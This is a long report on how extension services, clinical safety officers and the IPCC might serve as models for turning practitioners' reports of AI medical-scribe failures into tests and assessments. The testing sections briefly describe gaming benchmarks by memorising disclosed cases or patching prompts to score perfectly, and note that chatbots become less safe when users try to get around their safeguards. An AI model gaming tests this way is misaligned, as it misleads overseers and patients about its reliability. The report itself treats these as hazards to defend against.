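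Extension also linked local and national bodies. The US Geological Survey, a federal science agency, had the computing power to model a large aquifer, local water districts knew their own land and could monitor it, and extension offices helped to combine the two. As the districts developed, extension could offer them contacts with researchers built up over decades. County agents were only one part of this chain. In the survey, they reported frequent contact with farmers, nearby research stations and the state college, but not with everyone at every level. Similarly, a hospital agent would need a reliable contact at the scribe vendor, who would need one at the model company, but the agent would not need to know the engineers who train the language model.

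Cash (2000), in *In Order to Aid in Diffusing Useful and Practical Information*, finds that boundary organizations were instrumental in a system that successfully addresses water depletion in some parts of the region. He calls the study a "preliminary test", and its interviews are good evidence of how agents, farmers and scientists worked together but weaker evidence that this work saved water.

Every county has extension, so the study could only compare places where extension worked in different ways. A tradition of cooperation among farmers might lead to both a busy extension office and restrained pumping. The agents surveyed also had a stake in the system they were asked about.

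Nine counties are too few to separate the effect of extension from the effects of other differences among them. *Assessing and Addressing Cross-Scale Environmental Risks* (Cash, 1998) lists other features that could matter, such as giving one agency responsibility for both the quality and the quantity of water. *Local Groundwater Management Effectiveness in the Colorado and Kansas Ogallala Region* (White and Kromm, 1995) reports a survey of 330 irrigators and notes that groundwater districts in Kansas had more legal power than those in Colorado. A district with strong powers might slow depletion regardless of who supplied its models. Tracking the same counties before and after a change in their extension service would be a better test.

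### Why advice travelled down more easily than problems travelled up

Many other countries had extension services by the 1980s, and reviewers repeatedly found that these services were poorly connected to research. *A Conceptual Framework for Studying the Links between Agricultural Research and Technology* (Kaimowitz, Snyder and Engel, 1989) collected evidence of the problem. The US Agency for International Development had found that weak links between research and extension limited the use of research in 16 of 20 projects. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had found communication difficulties between research institutes and extension agencies in all 12 countries where it evaluated research projects. Both reviews covered selected projects, so the proportions may not hold for extension as a whole, but the problem was clearly common.

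Information was especially slow to travel from poor farmers to researchers. Kaimowitz and colleagues explain that in most low-income countries, large commercial farmers had long dealt with researchers directly. These farmers were few and came from similar backgrounds. Subsistence farmers dealt with extension workers, who had much lower status than the researchers and much higher status than the farmers. Extension workers passed advice down to farmers, but little information went back to researchers. Researchers often paid more attention during a famine, then lost interest once it had passed.

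Kaimowitz and colleagues suggest that institutions follow their staff's own preferences unless someone outside applies pressure. Without that pressure, researchers write for other scientists and stay at the experiment station. Extension workers face demands for credit and supplies, which give them less to discuss with researchers. Poor farmers are rarely organized well enough to object. This explanation is plausible, but it was a hypothesis for later case studies to examine.

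The way managers judged extension may also have contributed. FAO's *Agricultural and rural extension* lists eight approaches to extension and the usual measure of success for each, such as crop production, attendance, or how many farmers adopt the recommendations. None of the measures is the number of farmers' problems that researchers took up. An agent whose manager counts adoptions has much more reason to spend time persuading farmers than listening to them. A vendor that judges its hospital staff by how many doctors use the scribe would create the same incentive.

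The places where feedback is most needed may be the least able to provide it. Kaimowitz and colleagues observe that poor upland areas tend to have the most varied farming systems and the fewest scientists to study them. Similarly, a small rural clinic whose patients speak an unusual dialect could have many odd transcription errors and nobody to analyse them. The clinic might still benefit from the influence of larger users. Kaimowitz and colleagues cite an argument that poor farmers can gain when rich ones lobby for research, provided that both grow similar crops in similar conditions. In the same way, the clinic would benefit if a large hospital group persuaded a vendor to stop its scribe from omitting negatives, but not if the group complained only about specialist surgical terms.

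### Farmer-run trials and research levies

One attempted solution was to move experiments from the research station to the farm. *Resource-poor farmer participation in research* describes an approach called on-farm client-oriented research, in which farmers take part directly at several stages. *Institutional considerations in strengthening on-farm client-oriented research in national agricultural research systems* (Merrill-Sands, Biggs and colleagues, 1991) analysed more than 25 such efforts in nine developing countries and found that institutional and policy obstacles often made them less effective. The hardest thing to make routine was using farmers' feedback to set research priorities; even a trial run in a farmer's field with the farmer's help can still test a question the scientist chose.

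Farmers have more control if they start the project. Carr and Wilkinson (2005), in *Beyond participation*, write that agricultural science long assumed that scientists did research, which extension officers repackaged and "launched at farmers". They argue that the roles of scientists and farmers are now converging, and give two examples of boundary organizations where this happens: research groups started by producers, and committees that manage a river catchment. They suggest that such groups could greatly improve how farms manage natural resources, but two kinds of example can't show how often the groups succeed. In a hospital, the closest equivalent to a producers' group would be a few nurses who choose an error that bothers them, design a comparison of two scribes and ask a technical specialist to help.

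Farmers can also gain influence over research by helping to fund it. Australia's Grains Research and Development Corporation spends a levy on growers' crops, which the federal government supplements, and consults regional panels that include growers about what to fund. The levy is compulsory, so growers cannot benefit from the research without contributing. Researchers who want the money have to propose work that growers consider useful. A drawback is that growers may favour work on problems they expect next season over research that takes twenty years.

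Hospitals could raise a similar fund through a small surcharge on every scribe contract, with nurses and doctors helping to decide which failures to investigate. But the fund would achieve less than a farming levy, which can pay a plant breeder to produce a better variety. It could pay someone to diagnose a fault in a scribe, but that person would not have access to the model, so only the developer could retrain it.

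FAO wrote that a great deal had been published on linking research with extension "without any significant results", and saw more promise in grants that require institutions to work with each other and with farmers. But Kaimowitz and colleagues warn that when funders insist on better links, leaders may set up committees and publish documents just to look as though they are complying. A developer under public pressure could set up a panel of nurses for the same reason. One way to check would be to ask which decisions the panel had changed.

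### Different jobs need different arrangements

Extension may need more than one design. In *Toward a general theory of boundary work*, Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010) studied a research programme on land use at the edges of tropical forests, which had worked in South America, Africa and Asia since 1994. They found six kinds of boundary work, which differed in how people wanted to use the knowledge and in whether it came from one source or several. The table summarises their scheme.

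| Use of the knowledge | One source | Several sources | What users must accept about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Separating sound findings from unsound ones | Combining disciplines | Credibility |
| A decision by one user | Expert advice | Joint research with users, such as farmers | Credibility and salience |
| Negotiation among several users | Formal assessment | Bargaining between parties with rival evidence | Credibility, salience and legitimacy |

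A single fault in an AI scribe, such as dropping negatives, could call for all three uses. Researchers who want to know how often scribes do this mainly need sound methods. A hospital deciding whether to renew its contract also needs results from wards like its own, before the renewal date. If the hospital and the vendor disagree over whether the doctor's dictation caused the error, both must also believe the investigation was fair. Someone like a county agent is well suited to help with the renewal decision, but the dispute may require a mediator whom neither side employs.

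Clark and colleagues use Sumberjaya, an upland area of Sumatra, to illustrate the hardest kind of work. The authorities feared that coffee farming was damaging the water supply downstream, and in the early 1990s police evicted farmers from land classed as protected forest. The government later offered farmers conditional permits, but distrust on all sides slowed progress. Programme staff found that giving people research findings was not enough. They spent time with each party separately, took its knowledge seriously but examined it critically, and then held neutral meetings with all the parties. Their research showed that coffee farms with a mixture of trees could provide an income and protect the land. This finding made workable permits possible, and the permits were legally binding on everyone.

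The staff achieved this without an elected county committee or anything similar. No local institution had the trust of all sides, so the programme had to hold itself accountable, and its success depended heavily on the reputation of a few people. Clark and colleagues do not settle whether such work can continue once those people move on. Their account is partly an insiders' one, because two of them worked at the World Agroforestry Centre, under which the programme operated in Indonesia, but they also cite an independent analysis that found the permits had contributed significantly to sustainable development in the area.

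Clark and colleagues conclude that supplying information for decisions is probably enough when the parties have roughly equal power, but that otherwise the people working between them must manage the imbalance openly. A ward nurse has much less power than a large technology company, so an agent who only passed messages between them would leave the company free to ignore any it liked.

### Field engineers and clinical safety officers

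AI developers already employ people who work among their users. The software company Palantir popularised the title "forward-deployed engineer" for staff who work closely with a customer and adapt the product to its needs, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since hired people under the same title. Much like county agents, these engineers explain the system, try it on real work and see it fail in ways that nobody at headquarters predicted. They may also be able to directly contact the people who build the model, which a hospital's own staff usually cannot do.

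But the developer hires, pays and promotes the engineer. A customer can complain or cancel the contract, but has no formal say in whether the engineer keeps the job. The engineer therefore has a strong reason to fix anything that might lose the developer a sale, and much less reason to pursue an error that annoys nurses but that the executive who signs the contract never hears about. The quickest fix may also help only one customer. If the engineer rewrites one hospital's instructions so that its scribe stops dropping "denies", that hospital is satisfied, but the fault remains in the model and other hospitals aren't told about it.

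Hospitals in England have clinical safety officers. Two health service standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, have required both the manufacturer of health software and the organization that deploys it to appoint one. The officer is a registered clinician trained in risk management who oversees the record of known hazards and the written case that the software is safe to use. A nurse therefore has a named person to tell about the chest-pain note, and that person has a counterpart at the vendor who understands why the error is dangerous.

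Each officer still answers to one employer. The hospital's officer shares its fear of lawsuits, and the vendor's officer may hesitate to admit that other customers have reported the same error. A county agent, by contrast, answers to both farmers and the college. To reproduce this for AI, several hospitals and a developer could jointly fund a post, have a committee of practitioners recommend who fills it, and judge that person partly by how many reported faults the developer has corrected.

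Even a well-designed post would be harder to fill than the county agent's. A county agent's knowledge of local soils and crops stays useful for years, but a developer can replace a model within weeks. A hospital agent who had learned how an AI scribe behaves could then warn nurses about faults that no longer exist and miss new ones. The agent would have to spend more time rechecking each version, and knowing whom to call would stay useful longest.

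The agent would also have less influence over AI developers than an extension agent has over college researchers. A land-grant college exists partly to serve its own state, so its researchers are supposed to care about a local farmer's problem. The leading AI models come from a few private developers with customers around the world, and one hospital matters little to them. Developers also sell the models that the agent would be criticising, so admitting a fault could lose them customers, while a college can usually admit that a crop variety has failed without that risk.

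Public money made county agents available to farmers who could never have hired one. The National Academies defend public funding for extension partly because it can help turn research into practical applications with broad public benefits. If AI developers paid for similar agents for hospitals, they would probably send them to their largest customers, and if hospitals paid, the richest would get them first. Either way, small rural clinics would go without unless a government or charity covered the cost.

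## Turning a failure report into a test a developer can run

A failure report, such as the one about the chest-pain note, shows that a scribe made an error once. An engineer also needs to know how often the scribe makes that error and whether the next version still does. Engineers can find out both with a test, which is a set of inputs and rules for grading the outputs that they can run again on every new version. Building one takes clinical knowledge to decide what counts as an error and technical skill to reproduce it, so neither a hospital nor a vendor can easily do it alone.

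### From one note to a set of cases

The test's builders first remove anything that could identify the patient. This includes more than the name, because an exact age, a date and a rare disease may together point to one person. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of medical advice built from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rewrote each case by hand, changing details that made no difference to the right advice, such as exact ages and laboratory values.

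A scribe's input is harder to anonymize because a voice can identify the speaker. Actors can re-record the consultation. Fox and colleagues used consultations that included 57 between real clinicians and actors playing patients. But an actor may speak more clearly than the original patient, and the scribe may not repeat its error.

The tester therefore has to reproduce the failure. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so one correct rerun is only weak evidence against the report. If a scribe drops "denies" in 5% of its attempts at a particular recording, a single rerun has a 95% chance of being correct. The tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Even a tester who never sees it should not call the report false, since the vendor may have changed the product after the failure was reported.

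Next, the tester has to find out which part of the system failed. Many scribes produce a transcript before they write the note. If "denies" is missing from the transcript, the microphone or the speech recognition lost it. If the word is in the transcript but not in the note, the fault is in the language model or in the vendor's instructions to it. Running the model without those instructions may show which. This step usually needs the vendor's help. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between content that the model dropped and content that was never in the recording, such as a result the doctor read silently from a screen.

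The way a hospital sets up the product can also cause errors. Fox and colleagues gave the scribes no patient records, and the scribes sometimes invented a patient's identity or a date. A hospital that connects its scribe to its records would often fill in those details automatically. Excluding these two kinds of error from the count reduced the share of notes with a verified failure from 31.3% to 24.8%.

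A single reproduced case might reflect a quirk of one recording, so the tester writes variations on it. The doctor might say "no chest pain" or "hasn't had any chest pain", mention a different symptom, or put the negative at the end of a long list. Some cases should include patients who do have chest pain, because otherwise a scribe that always wrote "no chest pain" would get full marks.

Wu and colleagues gave specialists 20 AI-generated changes to each of their 100 cases. The specialists picked ten that altered the description of the patient but not the correct advice. Every model did worse on the altered cases, so a test with only one version of each case would have made the models look more reliable than they are.

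Invented test cases can be too easy. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios containing details that scribes tend to mishandle, and found verified failures in 18.3% of the resulting notes, compared with 43.4% for the recorded British consultations. Real conversations are presumably messier than invented ones, which is a good reason to keep test cases close to the original reports.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

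Grading criteria specify which outputs pass. In the chest-pain case, the note should record that the patient has no chest pain. Writing "reports chest pain" might count as a severe failure, and not mentioning chest pain as a lesser one.

The criteria should come from what people said in the consultation. Comparing the scribe's note with a doctor's note is simpler, but it would penalize the scribe for correctly recording details that the doctor got wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the audit by Fox and colleagues, checked clinician-written notes in two public collections against the transcripts and found 7 to 11 material errors per note.

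A hospital and a vendor should agree on how strict the grading will be before either sees any results, and use the same standard when they retest. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard.

Practitioners also need to agree with each other, or the vendor can dismiss a failure as one nurse's opinion. To check this, two or more grade the same outputs without seeing each other's answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones.

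Replacing the harshest graders would hardly have reduced disagreement, because differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Clarifying the cases was more promising, because the odds of disagreement more than doubled when a case lacked context or had ambiguous wording. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test writers can supply missing context, but Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that this factor accounts for only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

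Graders should agree more easily about a dropped negative than about the quality of medical advice, because they can check the recording to hear what the patient said. They may still disagree about how serious the error is.

Developers run tests too often for people to grade every output, so they use AI graders. The grader that Wu and colleagues built agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which AI judges showed almost no agreement, 0.04 on a similar scale, when they gave answers absolute scores. The difference may come from the task, because Wu and colleagues' grader only had to match a model's advice to a list of actions that physicians had already rated.

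AI graders also tend to overlook what a note leaves out, as the title of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* indicates. Asking the grader about each expected fact separately, such as whether the note says the patient has no chest pain, should reduce that problem.

### Cases the developer sees and cases it does not

Engineers need examples to find the cause of a fault. But they can then fit the product to those examples, deliberately or not, without fixing the wider problem. The tester therefore gives the developer one set of examples and holds out another.

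Wu and colleagues released 30% of their cases and withheld 70%. To see how cheating would affect scores, they gave one model the released cases with the recommended answers and trained another to memorise them. Both scored almost perfectly on the released cases but not on the withheld ones. None of the models they evaluated showed this gap.

All the variations on one failure report should go into the same set, or the developer could learn the held-out cases from their near-copies. Even then, a held-out set does not stay secret forever, because running a test on a vendor's servers means sending the vendor the questions. Wu and colleagues asked the companies behind specialised clinical tools for connections that would retain no data, but outsiders may struggle to check that a company complies. The tester will need new cases from time to time, which fresh failure reports can supply.

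### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 600 separate cases in which a doctor dictates a negative, and randomly assigns 300 to the disclosed set and 300 to the held-out set. The current scribe fails on 12 of the disclosed cases, or 4%. The vendor studies those failures and changes the product. The new version fails on 3 of the held-out cases, or 1%.

Each percentage is an estimate from a limited sample. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of such samples:

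(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of cases that failed, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96.

| Version | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 12 of 300 | 4% | about 2.3% to 6.9% |
| After the fix | 3 of 300 | 1% | about 0.3% to 2.9% |

The intervals overlap slightly, but the comparison still supports the claim that the scribe improved. If the fix had done nothing, each of the 15 failures would have been about equally likely to fall in either set, and a split of 12 to 3 or more uneven, in either direction, would happen only about 3.5% of the time.

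The size of the improvement is much less certain. The failure rate may have fallen by as little as 0.5 percentage points or as much as 6. The result doesn't mean that 1% of notes on the ward are wrong, because every test case contains a dictated negative, while many real notes may contain none or several. If the vendor still has the old version, the tester should run it on the held-out cases too, in case those cases are easier.

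Retesting on the disclosed cases would have shown much less, because a vendor could have added the 12 failing phrases to the scribe's instructions and scored 300 out of 300 while the scribe kept dropping negatives from other kinds of sentences.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the tester had instead written ten variations on each of 30 reports. A scribe that fails on one variation will often fail on the others, so each extra variation adds less information. Wu and colleagues measured correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on versions of the same case. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases would give about as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 independent ones. The interval around 4% would then run from about 1% to 13%, and the fall to 1% could easily be due to chance.

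Testing for rare but severe failures takes far more cases. Suppose a scribe leaves out a drug allergy once in every 1,000 notes. A test of 300 cases would have a 74% chance of finding no such error. As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of cases, so a perfect score on 300 cases is consistent with a rate of 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. Even at that rate, a hospital that writes 500,000 notes a year could have 500 dangerous ones. Testers can find rare failures sooner by choosing difficult cases, but the result is then a less reliable measure of how often the failures happen in ordinary use.

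### Tests that practitioners have helped to write

OpenAI built HealthBench, the test that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*) and 48,000 grading points (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the grading. Its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did the physicians' agreement with each other.

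HealthBench no longer separates models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project to evaluate medical AI, ran it in late 2026 on eight models, from leading systems to small ones. The standard deviation of their scores was at most 4 points out of 100, and the project dropped the test from its index.

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder successor that tests models on questions clinicians ask. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed, that OpenAI chose 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates, and that at least three physicians reviewed each task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the tasks came from doctors who were trying to make the models fail. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, while answers by physicians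 with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

When *InclusionMed* reran the test on newer models, performance varied greatly by topic. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.0 on communicating with patients but 56.3 on medical calculation. Across the ten models ranked highest in the project's overall index, scores on safety and ethics ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from scores by topic than from one overall score.

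OpenAI's models ranked first among those ten in all six areas of medical expertise. They did less well on PhysicianBench, in which AI agents carry out doctors' instructions in a simulated record system. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62% of its cases and GPT-6 Astra 46%. The two tests measure different skills, so the contrast does not prove that HealthBench Professional favours OpenAI. Still, OpenAI chose the cases for HealthBench Professional, and an OpenAI model grades the answers. In Wu and colleagues' own test, OpenAI's models also ranked first when models from Anthropic and Google did the grading, which is some evidence against simple favouritism by the grader.

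No AI developer owns Wu and colleagues' test, NOHARM, although three of its lead authors have consulted for Google DeepMind. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in the 100 cases, using a nine-point scale that covered both benefit and harm. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, all three raters' scores fell within a three-point span 95.5% of the time. This measure is more lenient than the yes-or-no agreement in HealthBench, so the two figures aren't comparable.

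In tests of 20 general models and four clinical tools, mostly in May and June 2026, following the AI's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a vital test. The grader often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it. Developers can submit newer models to the ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, which tests them automatically.

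AILuminate tests general chatbots and comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes people from universities and from small and large companies. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 24,000 prompts that try to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons hired three suppliers to write the prompts, half of which are for practice and half confidential. A group of AI models grades the answers. To train those models, three human raters labelled each sample answer and the majority decided. Ghosh and colleagues say errors by the automated graders are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed.

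The grades that MLCommons published for its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* ranged from "Poor" to "Very Good", but they cover models from 2024. No system on the list reached "Excellent", which allows at most 0.1% of answers to break the rules, or one answer in a category with 1,000 confidential prompts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that several frontier models received "Good" or "Very Good", and that every model tested became less safe when users tried to get around its safeguards.

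AILuminate's graders check whether a chatbot gives specialised advice, such as medical advice, without a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is accurate. This is reasonable for a test of general chatbots, though a high grade does not show that a chatbot is safe for a nurse to use on a ward.

The medical tests have gaps too. HealthBench, its successor and NOHARM rely on physicians, so they may miss errors that nurses would notice. A country could be identified for 338 of the 1,034 tasks in the five tests *InclusionMed* chose, and it was the United States for 318 of them. The project found no suitable test aimed mainly at patients and the public.

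### Buying experts' time

Developers can also pay for this knowledge. Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write questions, draft ideal answers and grade outputs for AI developers. A developer can recruit its own experts too. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who had reviewed over 700,000 sample answers by June 2026. Researchers turn the physicians' comments into grading criteria for comparing new models.

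Ordering test cases is much faster than waiting for failure reports. A developer can order 500 cases about drug allergies and expect to receive them on schedule, in the format its engineers use. A committee of hospitals might take months to agree on what an allergy case should look like.

A commissioned expert writes about failures that the expert or the developer can imagine. MLCommons encountered a version of this problem with language, because its suppliers could use machine translation but had only a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking Indian culture. It therefore asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organization, to write Hindi prompts with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers. They wrote 1,000 prompts about hate and 1,000 about sex-related crimes.

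Developers do collect some evidence from real use. Before OpenAI launched its product for clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations in their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. If each conversation counted once, about 28 did not meet that standard. Those 28 would be especially useful to a boundary organization, which would want to know what went wrong and whether other products make the same mistakes. OpenAI also monitors health conversations in ChatGPT, and reported that the share of responses flagged for possible factual errors fell by 71% in two months. This monitoring flags only the errors it can detect, and it does not capture later corrections, such as a nurse correcting the chart an hour afterward.

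The commercial route also gives the profession no more say than a developer's own expert panel does. The developer decides what to study and what score is good enough to release a product, and it can keep the results private. The suppliers' contracts with MLCommons gave MLCommons ownership of every prompt, and a commercial developer would have even more reason to demand the same. Under those terms, even well-paid nurses who wrote the cases could be unable to tell their own hospital what the scribe got wrong.

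A boundary organization could use commercial suppliers without giving up that control. Practitioners would choose the failures and approve the criteria, and a supplier would write the variations. The organization would own the cases and keep the held-out set.

### Putting the setting back

Critics object that such tests remove the setting in which a failure arose. The original scribe may have been listening to a tired doctor and a patient with a heavy accent in a room with a beeping monitor, and a clean transcript contains none of this. Timing can also matter if a doctor checks notes carefully in the morning but signs them in batches at night. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) points out that most comparisons of doctors and AI use simulated cases, and that such results do not establish safety in real care.

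Testers can restore part of the setting by recording background noise or by simulating the hospital's software, as PhysicianBench does. They can also include the people who use the product. Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians six cases each and varied whether they could use AI. The physicians did better with AI than without it, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. The transcripts showed that the AI had often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians then left out of their plans, which a test of the model alone would not have revealed. To test a scribe in a similar way, testers could delete negatives from draft notes and count how many of the errors doctors catch.

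Testing in live care answers the objection most fully. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) did this in a primary care clinic. A hospital could run a new version of its scribe silently beside the current one, with patients' consent, and have clinicians compare the two notes while they still remember the visit. The new version's mistakes would do no harm because nobody would treat patients based on its notes.

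Live testing is slow, however. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 notes would take thousands of visits to measure, and the vendor might replace the version before the study ended. Developers can run a recorded case a hundred times in an afternoon to see whether a fix worked, but nobody can repeat a live consultation exactly. Live testing is most useful for finding new failures and for checking the test itself. If a new version drops fewer negatives than the old one in the test but just as many on the ward, the test cases are missing something important, and the practitioners who reported the failures are the best people to ask what it is.

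## Combining many findings into one agreed assessment: climate bodies

A test measures how often one product makes one kind of error. A health minister deciding whether to regulate AI scribes needs a broader assessment, drawn from many tests, audits and failure reports, and some idea of how certain it is. Climate scientists have given governments such assessments since 1988 through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body. An AI safety institution could imitate the IPCC, or it could imitate climate organizations that do a very different job, such as helping dam managers prepare for the next rainy season.

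### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Scientists volunteer their time to assess what others have published, and the member governments are most involved at the beginning and the end. IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes the procedure:

1. **Scoping.** Governments, observer organizations and the IPCC's scientific leaders, known as the Bureau, nominate experts to draft an outline. The governments then agree on the scope, schedule and budget.
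2. **Choosing authors.** The same groups nominate authors, and the Bureau selects them. It looks for a balance of expertise, gender and region, and for a mixture of newcomers and people who have done the job before.
3. **First review.** The authors write a draft, and experts from anywhere in the world can volunteer to comment on it.
4. **Second review.** The authors revise the report and draft a short Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both. Each chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors have considered every comment. The IPCC later publishes the comments and the authors' responses.
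5. **Endorsement.** Governments accept the long report as a whole, but they approve the summary line by line.

Climate assessment authors give priority to peer-reviewed research but can also use government and industry reports if they check the reports' quality. Under a similar rule, an AI assessment could cite failure reports that a hospital had collected and verified.

Governments can influence a report well before they see a draft, by shaping its outline. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws partly on observations of IPCC meetings between 2014 and 2022, recounts that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" in outlines. Authors have considerable freedom in how they treat each topic, but they can more easily neglect one that the outline leaves out. If scribe vendors could keep the topic of omissions out of an outline, they might never have to dispute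 a finding about dropped negatives.

Authors also have to tell readers how sure they are. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define two scales for this. The confidence scale is a matter of judgement. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high" confidence. Confidence is not a probability. When authors can estimate a probability, they use the likelihood scale:

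| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Suppose three small studies all found that AI scribes drop more negatives when a patient speaks through an interpreter. An assessment might label this "limited evidence, high agreement". A hospital would know from this label that the studies agree but that a larger one could change the conclusion. The assessment would also have to give the reasons for that rating in its text.

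Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest asking each author to write down an estimate before the discussion starts. This step would be especially useful on a panel of nurses and engineers, where a nurse might otherwise defer to whoever sounds most technical.

### What governments gain and lose by approving the summary

Approving a summary usually takes a week. Delegates go through it line by line while the authors sit on a podium and answer questions. If a few delegates object to a sentence, they meet the authors informally at the back of the room. If many object, they form a "contact group", co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If they can't reach a compromise, the governments can record their disagreement or delete the text.

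In return, governments share ownership of the result. A country that has approved a sentence is generally expected not to dispute it later in climate negotiations. De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons for the IPCC's high legitimacy among policymakers, and adds that most government comments make the summary clearer. But after approving the summary of a 2018 report on 1.5°C of global warming, the United States stated that it did not endorse all the findings. It then joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a proposal to "welcome" the report at a UN summit.

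Approval also makes the wording more cautious. In the Associated Press article *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), IPCC scientist Chris Field says that scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments can only move them out. He gives this as a reason why IPCC findings "always feel so measured and carefully couched".

In Berlin in 2014, a contact group of governments removed almost 75% of the text on international cooperation from an IPCC summary, including nearly all the examples. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins, who had helped to lead the chapter on that topic, describes the process in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken* (Stavins, 2014). Governments reached the section at about 10 p.m. on a Friday and sent it to the contact group, which had two hours to find acceptable wording. Several of the group's members were also negotiators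 in the UN climate talks, so they were approving an assessment of their own work. One or two countries were sometimes enough to remove a sentence, because a single dissenting country can halt the whole process.

The three scientists who chaired that part of the assessment replied to Stavins in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They acknowledged the deletions but pointed out that the authors had agreed to the final text and that the underlying chapter was unchanged. Stavins accepts that the chapter kept its integrity. But the full report was more than 2,000 pages long and the summary 33, so many policymakers presumably never saw what the governments had removed.

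Authors have some power too. De Pryck cites the philosopher John Broome, who recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from another IPCC report. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative and reached a compromise the next day.

Reaching unanimity also takes time. In October 2026, governments failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree when to publish the next three reports. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), they disagree over whether all three should appear before a UN review of climate action ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in supporting a later date for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, explains that the earlier schedule would leave authors less than three years, and lists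 the four timetables under discussion, whose completion dates span only ten months, from September 2028 to July 2029.

The governments resumed their talks in December. They agreed on a budget for 2027 just before the existing one ran out, but postponed talks on the timetable until March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group writing the physical science report, thought the IPCC's announcement of the deal "optimistic", even "misleading", because work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

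If each scribe vendor had as much power as an IPCC member, a single vendor could replace a sentence about dropped negatives with one saying that documentation quality varies. All the vendors would endorse the new sentence, but it would be useless to a nurse.

### Climate services for particular users

The International Research Institute for Climate Prediction grew out of a successful forecast. In 1986, two scientists predicted an El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall, for the following year. David Guston writes in his workshop report with colleagues that Peru's farm production fell seriously during the unpredicted El Niño of 1982–83 but grew modestly in 1987, when rainfall was similarly low. Other things may have changed between those years, but the comparison helped persuade the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to fund an institute that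 would make regular forecasts and help people use them.

Its users wanted different forecasts from the ones climate modellers usually made. One staff member said every farmer will ask "what will happen in my backyard?" Modellers already knew that finer detail was better, but Guston argues that an institute can still find out exactly what detail users need and keep pressing modellers to supply it. The institute also developed a standard forecast format that gives the chances of a season's rainfall being in the wettest, middle or driest third of years.

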